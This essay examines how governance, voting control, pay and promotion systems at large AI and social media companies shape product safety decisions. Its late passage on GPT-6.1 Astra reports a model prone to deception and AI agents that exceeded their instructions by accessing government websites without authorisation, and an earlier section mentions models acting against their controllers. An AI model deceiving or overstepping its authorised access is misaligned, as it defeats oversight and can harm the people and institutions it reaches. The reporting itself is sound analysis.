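# Incentives inside large AI and social media companies

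## Who makes the decisions in a large technology company

Much of the world uses products made by large AI and social media companies every day. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, averaged 3.58 billion daily users across its apps in December 2025, according to the *Proxy Statement* (2026) it sent shareholders before their annual vote. A far smaller group of employees, executives and directors decides what such products do, when to release them and how much to spend on preventing harm. An incentive, such as a promotion or a rising share price, makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person deciding. Critics of the industry say these incentives influence the companies more than public safety does. Whether they are right depends partly on who makes each decision and who can overrule or dismiss that person.

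Six companies matter most to the question. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Google makes the Gemini models and runs its search engine and YouTube. Meta runs social networks and trains AI models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok chatbot. These five are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing and owns a large stake in OpenAI.

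### From shareholders to engineers

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. Their main power is to elect the board of directors, and they also vote on a few large matters such as mergers. For example, shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, elect every director each year and can remove directors with or without cause, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

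The board is small: Alphabet nominated ten directors in 2026 and Meta twelve. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also approves the largest plans and oversees risk, often through committees. Alphabet added a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and Meta created a risk and strategy committee the same year. Most directors have other jobs and meet only occasionally, so they depend on management for much of what they know about a product.

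The chief executive appoints the senior executives, divides the budget among them and makes the final decision on most launches. Below them, product managers decide what a team should build and in what order, and engineers decide how to build it. Safety staff test products, write the rules for acceptable use and recommend changes. Social media companies often call this work trust and safety, while AI companies have teams with names such as alignment or safeguards. Executives decide how much authority these teams have, so some can block a launch and others can only advise against it. Managers at each level can dismiss the people below them, while an engineer who thinks the chief executive is wrong can object, go to a regulator or leave.

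### One product, from proposal to release

This example follows a hypothetical study assistant for teenagers, a chatbot inside a social media app that helps with homework and can also message users first. Procedures differ between companies, and the decision process described here is simplified.

The assistant begins as a document in which a product manager describes it, names the intended users and picks a measure of success, perhaps the share of teenagers who return each day. The plan is easiest to change at this stage, and anyone who reads the draft can suggest leaving out the unprompted messages or limiting the assistant to older users. But the team has built nothing yet, so there is no evidence of harm to point to, and the safety staff may not have seen the draft.

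An executive decides whether a project gets engineers and computing power. She can refuse or attach a condition, such as requiring the team to finish its safety tests before it names a launch date. Over the following months, the engineers settle hundreds of details that no executive will review, including what an AI assistant does when a student writes about wanting to die. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault can record it as a defect that blocks the release. Colleagues must then fix it or argue that it is minor.

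Safety staff try to provoke harmful answers from the assistant, a practice known as red-teaming. Suppose they find that it responds well to most talk of self-harm but fails in very long conversations, so they ask for a six-week delay. The product manager opposes the delay at the launch review, where product, legal, privacy and safety staff share their findings. The dispute then goes to an executive who is responsible for both the product's growth and its safety. At many companies, that executive's decision is final.

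Companies commonly release a feature to a small share of users first, say 1%, and compare them with everyone else. The trial gives the team another chance to cancel the feature, but only because of harms that the trial measures. A rise in daily use shows within days, while lost sleep or dependence may take months to develop and may never appear in the company's data.

Few product features reach the board, but a new frontier model may. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, a committee of the parent nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. After a release, the company can still add limits or withdraw the product, and regulators and courts can intervene.

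Someone could therefore delay the assistant at any stage, but doing so gets harder as the launch approaches. A change in the first week only requires rewriting a paragraph, but by the last week it requires breaking a launch date that executives have already promised to others, and only a senior person can order that.

### The agency problem

Almost everyone involved in a large technology company's decisions acts on someone else's behalf. An agency problem arises when one person acts for another but has different interests and knows more. For example, an estate agent selling a house on a 2% commission may have an offer of £300,000 and think that another month of viewings might bring £310,000. The higher price would earn the owner an extra £9,800 after commission and the agent an extra £200. The agent therefore has good reason to call the first offer excellent, and the owner, who knows the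 local market less well, cannot easily tell whether the advice is honest.

At each level of a large technology company, people make decisions on behalf of others whose interests may differ from their own. Shareholders rely on directors, directors on the chief executive, and the chief executive on managers several levels down. A product manager working on an AI study assistant, for example, knows better than any of them whether it is ready, but may gain more from launching it this quarter than from waiting until it is. Companies try to reduce this conflict with reviews, audits and pay in shares.

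Those remedies bring employees closer to what shareholders want. The teenagers who use the assistant are not part of the chain and cannot appoint or dismiss anyone in it. Economists call harm that a business does to others without paying for it an externality, and a company can produce one even if all its employees are perfectly loyal. A manager who rushes out a product that later costs the company a fortune has failed the shareholders, but one whose product harms users and makes money has served them, at least until a court or regulator makes the company pay. Better supervision by the shareholders would not prevent that harm to users.

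### Duty, ownership and votes

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to inform themselves before they decide (care) and not to put their own interests first (loyalty). American courts seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and no personal stake, so a board that delays a product for safety runs little legal risk if it can justify the delay as serving the company's long-term interest.

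Technology companies pay many employees partly in equity, or shares of ownership in the company, which gives them a stake in the share price. Vesting is the schedule on which employees come to own the equity they were promised. If an engineer's 4,000 shares vest evenly over four years and the engineer leaves after two, they keep 2,000 and forfeit the rest. Meta pays its executives largely in shares that vest as they stay at the company, though Zuckerberg, who already owns a large block, takes a salary of $1 and receives no new shares.

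Under a dual-class structure, some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 90 with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, while owning 10% of the company. These structures have become more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, as did 41% of all new listings, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

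A chief executive whose shares carry extra votes can control the board that oversees him. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, board chair and chief executive. The board can dismiss him as chief executive, but he controls most of the votes that elect the board. Eleven of the twelve nominees in 2026 counted as independent directors, and none of them could win a seat against his wishes. That year, investors with more than $800 million of Meta stock proposed that the company report on linking executives' pay to child safety, according to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2026), whose members press companies on social questions. The proposal could not pass without Zuckerberg's votes.

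A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, does not rank the three. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule under which its directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

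### Safety decisions and two kinds of harm

A safety decision is a choice to release, delay, change, test or withdraw a product when users or the public could be harmed. The product manager who drops the unprompted messages from the study assistant is making a safety decision. So is the executive who shortens the testing period, even if nobody at the meeting mentions safety.

Some of the harms, such as addiction, fraud, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children, already affect users. Researchers and courts can examine them through medical records, complaints, internal company measurements and sworn testimony. ICCR told fellow shareholders that in March 2026 jurors in New Mexico found Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms while sexual predators were using them to reach children, and set civil penalties of $375 million. Such a verdict is strong evidence about what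 a company told the public. How much an app adds to depression among teenagers in general is a harder, statistical question.

The other kind is the very large-scale harm that people fear from advanced AI. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, or act against the people who are supposed to control it. The companies take this possibility seriously enough to tell investors about it. Anthropic's filing, as Lichtenberg noted, includes warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No such catastrophe has happened, so the evidence consists of tests of what models can do, smaller incidents and expert judgement, and informed people interpret it very differently.

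Companies also have different incentives to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent the harms they already cause. When someone sues over an injury, executives can weigh the cost of the lawsuit against revenue. Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not occurred, and the damages from a large enough one could exceed what the company can pay. A company's record on present harm is therefore an uncertain guide to how it would handle the risk of catastrophe.

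### Legal form and voting power at six companies

Since October 2025, three of the six companies have changed their legal form, their owners or their voting structure. xAI has changed the most. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company, became a benefit corporation (Nevada's counterpart to the PBC) a month later, and gave up that status in May 2024. It merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Control of xAI now depends on voting power in SpaceX. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class B shares that carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and states that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes.

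OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. At that date the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation appoints every director regardless of these stakes, but others can also remove directors, as Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan, points out. The public cannot yet buy OpenAI's shares. In September, Sam Altman, the chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

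Anthropic went public in November 2026 with an unusual division of power. Its seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, but a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects the majority of the board.

The founders of Google and Meta still control them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about 53% of the votes at Alphabet. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the Principles for Responsible Investment network, puts Mark Zuckerberg's voting power at more than 61%. In 2026, Meta's board opposed a proposal on the company's dual-class structure, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling shareholder.

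| Company | Legal form, December 2026 | Who holds most votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC, not listed | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all directors |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed | Co-founders jointly, 50.1% on most matters; a trust elects most of the board |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 53% together |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, more than 61% |
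| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Elon Musk, through ten-vote shares |
| Microsoft | Ordinary for-profit corporation | No single holder; fund managers own the largest blocks |

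## The argument that personal advancement and profit steer AI products

Critics of AI and social media companies argue that personal ambition and profit explain what the companies release better than concern for safety does. For example, a product manager who wants to launch a study assistant on time, an executive with a revenue target and a board that answers to investors may all prefer the same launch date. The critics' argument has several steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

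### The premises and the conclusion

1. People in these companies mostly do what advances their pay, rank and standing.
2. Pay, rank and standing depend more on growth and launches than on preventing harm.
3. When profit or growth conflicts with safety, investors and boards favour profit or growth.
4. Nothing else inside the company, such as its mission or its safety staff, offsets these pressures.
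5. Nothing outside the company, such as courts, regulators or public opinion, offsets them either.

Conclusion: the products are less safe than they would be if the people deciding fully counted harm to the public.

Suppose a six-week delay would cost the company $2 million in revenue and spare users $5 million worth of harm. The delay is worthwhile if everyone's losses are counted. But if the company expects lawsuits to make it pay for only a tenth of the harm, waiting saves it $500,000, so it does better by launching on time. The product manager may have even less reason to wait. Her career incentive (the decision's effect on her promotion, pay, reputation or next job) depends on this year's launch, while a lawsuit might arrive after she has moved to another team.

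The premises about what happens "inside" and "outside" the company are the easiest to attack, because each contains the word "nothing". In the example, the company would gain by waiting if it expected to pay for more than 40% of the harm, so even imperfect courts could be enough. Hasnas (2019), who writes on law and business ethics, argues that damages, fines and lost reputation are more than enough to stop people from using a company to cause harm while escaping responsibility for it. That is plausible when a victim can trace an injury to a product, but less so when the harm is hard to trace or too large for the company to pay for. A careful critic can also concede that courts and safety teams help, and claim only that they do not help enough.

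### Weak and strong forms

The weak form of the argument is that incentives influence close decisions. When the evidence about a risk is ambiguous and a delay would be expensive, people who stand to gain from the launch judge the risk to be a little smaller than others would. The strong form is that incentives determine decisions, so someone who knew how each choice would affect profits and careers could predict the outcome, even when the evidence of serious harm was clear.

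Establishing the weak form takes a pattern of cases, since either choice is reasonable in any one close decision. If independent reviewers identified 100 evenly balanced decisions and found that 70 had gone in favour of launching, chance would be a poor explanation, because a fair coin gives 70 or more heads in 100 throws only about once in 25,000 attempts. Nobody outside the companies has such a list, and decisions that went badly are more likely to become public. A more practical method is to look at what happens when a company changes how it pays or promotes people and little else changes.

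The strong form requires cases in which decision-makers knew of a serious danger, could have reduced it at a bearable cost, and refused for commercial reasons. Counterexamples must also be rare. One company voluntarily giving up a large amount of revenue for safety is a problem for the strong form, but the weak form could still be true after dozens of such cases.

### Three explanations that are easy to confuse with it

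Putting better people in charge of the companies would not be enough to solve the problem, because ordinary people following a procedure can also do something terrible. The essay *Accountability Sinks* recounts how 440 squirrels arrived on a KLM flight from Beijing in April 1999 without import papers. The airline could not send them on to the customer in Athens, and nobody was able to correct the error or send them back. Airport staff put them all through an industrial shredder on an order from the Dutch agriculture ministry. KLM's management later called the order unethical, but said the employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying it. This could happen without anyone being cruel or chasing a promotion, so harm done by decent people is not in itself evidence that profit was the cause.

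Such cases also make it hard to know whom to blame. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are agents that others can address and reason with, and that we can therefore hold corporations themselves responsible for what they do.

**Rivalry forces every company to hurry.** On this view, each company would slow down if the others did. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, which evaluates AI systems independently. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes colleagues who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they stay, but less conscientious people will replace them if they leave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed slowing the most powerful models, but Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*,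 points out that his limits depend on the whole industry coordinating.

If rivalry is what makes companies rush, a company with no rivals would take its time, and a binding agreement among today's companies would have much the same effect. If careers and profit are the cause, a company with no rivals would still rush, because its managers would still want promotions and its investors would still want revenue sooner. In practice the pressures add up, because a company loses more from each week of delay when a competitor is ready to launch.

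**Staff sincerely believe that releasing models quickly is right.** In a September 2026 post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Astra*, Sam Altman defended releasing new models, arguing that people need to see how they behave in practice and to understand "where AI is going". Reece, a blogger who writes as a user of the models, largely agrees, so people can evidently hold this belief without an AI company paying them to. One of Reece's reasons is that Chinese developers will keep improving models that anyone can download.

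Incentives can influence even sincere people. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, now campaigns against the race to build it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that he played down the risks for years through motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to continue the work. Bengio was a university researcher with no product deadlines. If attachment to one's own work can bias an academic in this way, a large block of shares could plausibly do the same to a sincere executive.

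### If every employee were conscientious

A thought experiment helps separate people's motives from the rules they work under. Suppose everyone at the company building the study assistant became honest about risks and willing to give up some pay to prevent serious harm to strangers, while the budgets, promotion rules, measures of success, investors and competitors stayed the same.

Some things would improve at once. The safety staff would report plainly that the assistant fails in very long conversations, and the product manager would no longer call the fault minor just to protect the launch date. Anyone hiding a danger would disclose it.

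Even honest people would make decisions with lopsided information, because the trial release would still reveal growth sooner than harm. They might also lack the skill to find the fault. An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, describes a conversation in which someone, asked to name organisations fit to develop advanced AI, listed ones that seemed generally trustworthy. The essay objects that trustworthiness is different from the specific competence the task requires.

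The promotion rules would also still affect who runs teams. If managers who launch on time rise faster, then after a few years they run most of the teams, even though they all mean well. A conscientious manager might want to change those rules, but only senior people can, and what they can do depends on who can remove them. A conscientious founder with Mark Zuckerberg's voting control could accept lower profits for as long as he liked. At Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, investors could elect directors who would replace a chief executive who did the same.

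An employee who loses the argument has few choices. In the teaching case *Occidental Engineering Case Study* (McFarland, 2012), an engineer, Wayne, fails to persuade his manager that some software is too defective to certify. He can do as she orders, refuse to cooperate, or actively oppose her. Umoh describes a similar choice in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, "exit" for leaving an institution and "voice" for trying to change it from within. Refusing or leaving may keep Wayne's conscience clear, but the software could still be released if someone else certifies it.

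Part of this experiment is now happening. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that many employees no longer think the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profit. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back "even when it costs us". The staff's fears show a disagreement but not how the executives will settle it, and the companies had not released the models when the story appeared in November 2026.

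### How responsible employees could make up an irresponsible company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (Kovarik, 2025), another LessWrong essay, is the fullest attempt to explain how good people could produce a reckless company. It starts with a deliberately unrealistic choice, in which an AI company can either take a 10% chance of destroying the world or accept the certain loss of 20% of its market share. Everyone knows that the risky option brings no benefit, since nothing happens if the world survives.

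Kovarik argues that a company that cared only about money should still take the risk, because financially the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. If the company is worth $100 billion and its value moves in line with its market share, the cautious option leaves it worth $80 billion. The risky option leaves it worth $90 billion on average, since it loses nothing nine times out of ten and everything the other time. On these figures, the company should accept any risk of destroying the world below 20%. A 10% risk means more than 800 million deaths on average, which the calculation leaves out. The example covers only the company's financial interest. Its shareholders would die too, so even a selfish one has reason to object.

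Kovarik then asks how such a company could take the risk even if every employee preferred caution, and suggests several mechanisms. Nobody has to plan these mechanisms, because competition favours companies whose ordinary habits happen to protect their profits. In a long reply, a commenter called leogao, who writes as an OpenAI employee, offers what he calls guesses about which mechanisms matter there.

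People do things for a salary that they would not do for nothing, and for a large enough one they might take risks with the world. Kovarik gives this argument little weight, since high pay would not persuade everyone, and those it did persuade would hardly count as responsible. Leogao thinks that many senior people are no longer driven by money, and that very able people who are tend to leave after a few years. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, is a clear exception to the premise about self-interest. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

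Executives may feel that their fiduciary duty to shareholders obliges them to choose profit. Kovarik doubts that this is the main cause and suspects that the threat of a lawsuit is sometimes an excuse for not making trouble. That suspicion fits the law, which gives directors wide freedom to justify a delay.

**Selective hiring** can lead a company's staff to underestimate a risk without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and five applicants put it at 1%, 4%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Their average is right. But if only those who put the risk below 5% end up working at the company, its staff will sincerely believe that the risk is 2.5% on average. A company might also favour people who are reluctant to speak up. Leogao calls selective hiring "very real", but he mostly describes people selecting themselves. He says many who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and many who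 care a great deal leave because of the stress. He adds that most of his colleagues do not take the risk of extinction seriously.

Another commenter said that last point was unsurprising but insane, given how often the heads of the companies talk about extinction. Leogao answered that for most people a job is just a job, and that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, too fast to keep a common culture. Someone replied that OpenAI had not always been like this, and that a company that makes worried people feel unwelcome is filtering them out, regardless of its hiring policy.

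If a company replaces anyone who objects with someone who complies, the objector loses a job and the project continues. Each employee may therefore comply, even though all of them together could stop the project. Kovarik notes that the company also loses time and skill when it replaces people, and advises against complying. The pressure to comply depends on a supply of willing replacements and on employees not knowing that their colleagues would refuse too, so it would be much weaker in a company where everyone was openly conscientious. Leogao confirms that people justify their work by saying that someone else would do it. But he knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on concerns about extinction, and the circumstances were complicated. Most of the others, he wrote, left because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

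A company may fail to recognise a danger when the relevant facts are split among teams that seldom talk. Leogao doubts that deliberate secrecy explains much of this separation. In his account, teams in a large company drift apart unless someone works to connect them, and even when they do talk, changing what they do often takes a lot of work from senior management.

**Promotion and resources.** A company can praise safety while giving people and computing power to whichever teams help revenue most. leogao's account supports the essay most directly on this point. He says people whose work is obviously useful to the company get promotions and resources, and safety research gets "a huge boost" if it also improves the model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. He considers this understandable, because a company that spent its resources otherwise would fail. Research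 on more distant dangers still struggles to get resources as a result.

Kovarik presents the list as proof that such a company could exist. The essay leaves open how strong each mechanism is and whether their combined effect in real companies is harmful. One commenter thought it missed something at least as important, which is that many employees believe their company's survival makes the world safer because a less careful competitor would otherwise take its place. That may be a good reason to stay at the most careful company, but the commenter was troubled that people at so many companies believe this of their own employer, since they cannot all be right.

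The argument also risks becoming impossible to disprove. If a study found no bias in hiring, a critic could always propose a subtler bias that the study had missed, and Kovarik warns against this in the comments. Leogao's account is limited to one person's impressions of one company in 2025. In it, selection and the allocation of resources appear more important than dismissals or secrecy, which is closer to the weak form of the argument than to the strong one.

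### Four questions to ask of each case

Since the same decision can fit several explanations, four questions help to judge what a particular case is worth as evidence.

- **Was there a known risk?** The people deciding must have known of a specific danger beforehand. A harm that nobody foresaw may show carelessness, but it does not show that anyone preferred profit to safety.
- **Was there a cheaper or faster option?** If the safe choice was also the cheap one, making it reveals nothing about incentives.
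- **Is there a recorded reason?** An email or a set of minutes from the time is better evidence than a press statement or a memory of events after a resignation.
- **Is there a rival explanation?** Competition, sincere belief, incompetence or outside pressure might have produced the same decision.

The questions apply to good conduct as well as bad. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The risk was known, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, because the model had scored poorly on safety tests and was more prone to deception than earlier ones. OpenAI had the faster option of releasing it on schedule. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", though this was a public statement from an interested party.

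The rival explanation, that outside pressure persuaded OpenAI to delay its latest model, is harder to dismiss. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI had also recently disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The delay is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies always put revenue first. But if outside pressure caused it, the case is mainly evidence against the premise that nothing outside a company restrains it, and only weak evidence about the incentives inside.

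## Promotion, performance reviews and work that is hard to measure

The first two premises of the critics' argument are that employees mostly do what advances their careers, and that launches and growth advance careers more than preventing harm does. Economists and management scholars have studied such incentive problems for decades, usually with executives, sales staff or teachers in mind. Their theories predict what employees will neglect if the second premise is true, which depends on how particular companies review and promote their staff.

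### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, an essay about organisations whose rewards discourage the behaviour their leaders say they want. Universities hope that professors will teach well, for example, but promote them for research. Kerr blamed this partly on managers' fondness for objective measures and easily visible behaviour.

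Another of his examples comes from medicine. A doctor may be sued for sending a sick patient home, but earns a fee for treating a healthy one and seldom hears a complaint. This encourages too much caution. Technology companies could create the same incentive if releasing a harmful product damaged careers as reliably as missing a launch date does.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that many organisations must serve two contradictory goals, and may do well to reward one while hoping for the other. A company might reward product managers for speed because it expects safety staff to be cautious, but this only works if the safety staff have enough power to slow a launch. Pay is also just one influence on behaviour, and *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises accounting researchers who treat bonus plans as if they were the whole reward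 system.

### Promotion as a contest

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, though her skills have not tripled. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explain this by treating the president's salary as a prize meant to motivate everyone below who hopes to become president.

In one model of promotion, two employees compete for a prize that the company has fixed in advance. Output depends on effort and luck, and whoever produces more wins, however small the margin. A little more effort is worth the gap between the winner's and loser's pay, multiplied by the increase in an employee's chance of winning, and she works harder until she would want more than that for any further effort. If the gap is $100,000 and an extra hour a week raises her chance by one percentage point, that hour is worth $1,000 to her, or $2,000 if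 the gap is $200,000. Her rival reasons in the same way, so a larger gap makes both work harder while each still has an even chance of winning.

Companies may prefer promotion contests because it is often cheaper to judge who did better than to measure what each person produced. Lazear and Rosen considered only how hard people work, but their reasoning suggests that contestants will concentrate on whatever the judges compare. Suppose two product managers want the same director's post, and one delays her launch by six weeks to finish the safety tests. She falls behind if the executives compare launches, even if the delay was good for the company. She would lose less if the company promoted everyone who reached a fixed standard, because she could still reach it later.

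People also work for their reputations when there is no bonus or contest. In the model in Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, use it to estimate talent, and set next year's wage accordingly. An employee therefore works hard now to look talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, so she does not fool them, but if she relaxed she would look less able than she is. The pressure is usually greatest early in a career, when employers know least about her. Heinsalu (2018) corrected errors in Holmström's mathematics without changing the general results.

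Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm a company, because what improves a manager's reputation may have little to do with what earns the company money. Her reputation may depend even less on public safety, since future employers can look up what she launched but not the injuries she prevented.

### Forty hours and two tasks

If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) start from this concern in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* and argue that rewards affect both how hard people work and how they divide their attention between tasks.

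A simplified version of their model applies to the study assistant. An employee has 40 hours a week to divide between preparing the launch and testing for safety. An hour on the launch adds 1 point to her performance review, while an hour on safety adds 0.2 points because managers seldom see the harm she prevented. But the public gets 3 units of benefit from an hour on safety and 1 from an hour on the launch.

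If she cares only about her review, she will spend all 40 hours on the launch, because she would lose 0.8 points for each hour she moved to safety, whether it was the first or the fortieth. She would make the same choice even if a safety hour earned 0.9 points.

Suppose she also cares about the teenagers who will use the assistant. Her first hour of safety work gives her satisfaction worth 2 points, and each further hour gives 0.1 less, because she deals with the most worrying faults first. She continues as long as this satisfaction plus the 0.2 review points is worth more than the 1 point from launch work. She therefore stops after 12 hours, because a thirteenth would leave her no better off. Someone whose first hour brought satisfaction worth only 0.7 points would do no safety work at all, despite caring about users.

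The company could get more safety work from the employee who cares by making launches count for less. If a launch hour earned 0.5 points, she would spend 17 hours on safety, even though the company measured safety work no better than before.

| Situation | Launch hours | Safety hours | Review points | Benefit to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She cares only about her review | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
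| She also cares about users | 28 | 12 | 30.4 | 64 |
| She cares about users, and launches earn half as much | 23 | 17 | 14.9 | 74 |

This example fixes the week at 40 hours, but weaker rewards can also reduce the total amount of work. Holmström and Milgrom think the loss may be small, because many people willingly work up to some limit for a fixed salary. Within that limit they do not mind how they divide their time, so they will do what the employer asks. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract in the model has no performance pay. The economists use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. With a bonus, the builder would hurry, and the homeowner could not easily check what he had skipped.

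They also derive a formula for the best reward. In its simplest form, it applies to an employee who does some of both tasks and does not mind an uncertain income, when nobody can measure the second task:

best reward for a launch hour = value of a launch hour − (value of a safety hour × safety hours that it displaces)

Suppose an hour of launch work is worth 1 to the company and an hour of safety work is worth 3. If each extra hour an employee spends on launches takes half an hour from safety work and the rest from her free time, the best reward for a launch hour is 1 − (0.5 × 3) = −0.5, so the company should discourage launch work. If it took only a quarter of an hour from safety work, the best reward would be 0.25.

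But the best reward depends on what an hour of work is worth to the employer, and 3 is what a safety hour is worth to the public. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm it causes would value a safety hour at 0.3. Its best reward for a launch hour would then be 0.85, even if that hour displaces half an hour of safety work. Strong rewards for launching can therefore come from badly designed reviews, which shareholders would also want to fix, or from reviews that serve shareholders well.

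### What counts as impact at Google and Meta

Google told prospective applicants that it rates employees once a year and promotes them twice a year, under a system introduced in May 2022. The five ratings describe levels of impact, from "Not Enough Impact" to "Transformative Impact". Google gave managers more money to reward high performers and paid for it by slightly reducing bonus and equity multipliers for two of the middle ratings, according to a 2025 memo quoted in HR Grapevine (2025).

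The system also has some features of a contest. When Google introduced it, executives expected up to 6% of staff to receive low ratings, compared with 2% before, and the share in the top two categories to fall from 27% to 22%, according to TechRadar's *Google is overhauling its employee performance systems*. Victor reported in *10,000 Google Employees Could Be Rated as Low Performers* that Google asked managers to pick out the 6%, or roughly 10,000 people, by their impact on the business.

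"Impact" could include preventing harm, but an engineer who stops a leak of private data would have to persuade her manager that the leak would otherwise have happened. In *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping services running, Google engineers write that the company judges product developers largely on how fast they deliver, which creates "an incentive to push new code as quickly as possible". It judges the engineers who keep services running on reliability, which gives them a reason to resist frequent changes.

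This is strong evidence for the second premise because Google published it about itself, in a book meant to help other engineers. But an early version appeared in 2015, and the chapter is about services that stop working. It does not show how Google now judges the teams that build Gemini, or what happens to someone who delays a product because it might harm teenagers.

*Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) describes Checkpoint, the review system Meta announced in January 2026, and quotes a spokesperson on the company's "impact-based culture". Meta expected to rate about 20% of staff "Outstanding" and pay them double their base bonus. About 70% would be rated "Excellent" and receive 115% of their base bonus, another 7% would receive at most half, and the last 3% would receive no bonus. For someone with a base bonus of $20,000, moving up from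 "Excellent" to "Outstanding" would be worth $17,000, and a few people with that base bonus could receive as much as $60,000.

Checkpoint has two review cycles a year, each with its own bonus. An employee who launches a feature in March could collect two bonuses before anyone knows whether the feature affects users' sleep or mood over a year.

From 2026, Meta's performance reviews include each person's "AI-driven impact", and Janelle Gale, the head of personnel, wrote that Meta wanted to recognise people who help it adopt AI faster, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). Checkpoint can also draw on about 200 other measurements, including errors in an engineer's code and how much code the engineer wrote without AI, according to Heise's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage*. Reviews can therefore penalise poor-quality code, but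 a feature that sends teenagers messages late at night might be harmful without containing any coding errors.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond (2025) that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that privacy is neither what Meta mainly evaluates them on nor "what they are incentivized to prioritize". Their article, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, also reports that Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch, among other measures. Krieger had left Meta three years before he spoke, and his former role may have inclined him to think the company undervalued that work. Even so, his account matches what Google's engineers wrote about their own company.

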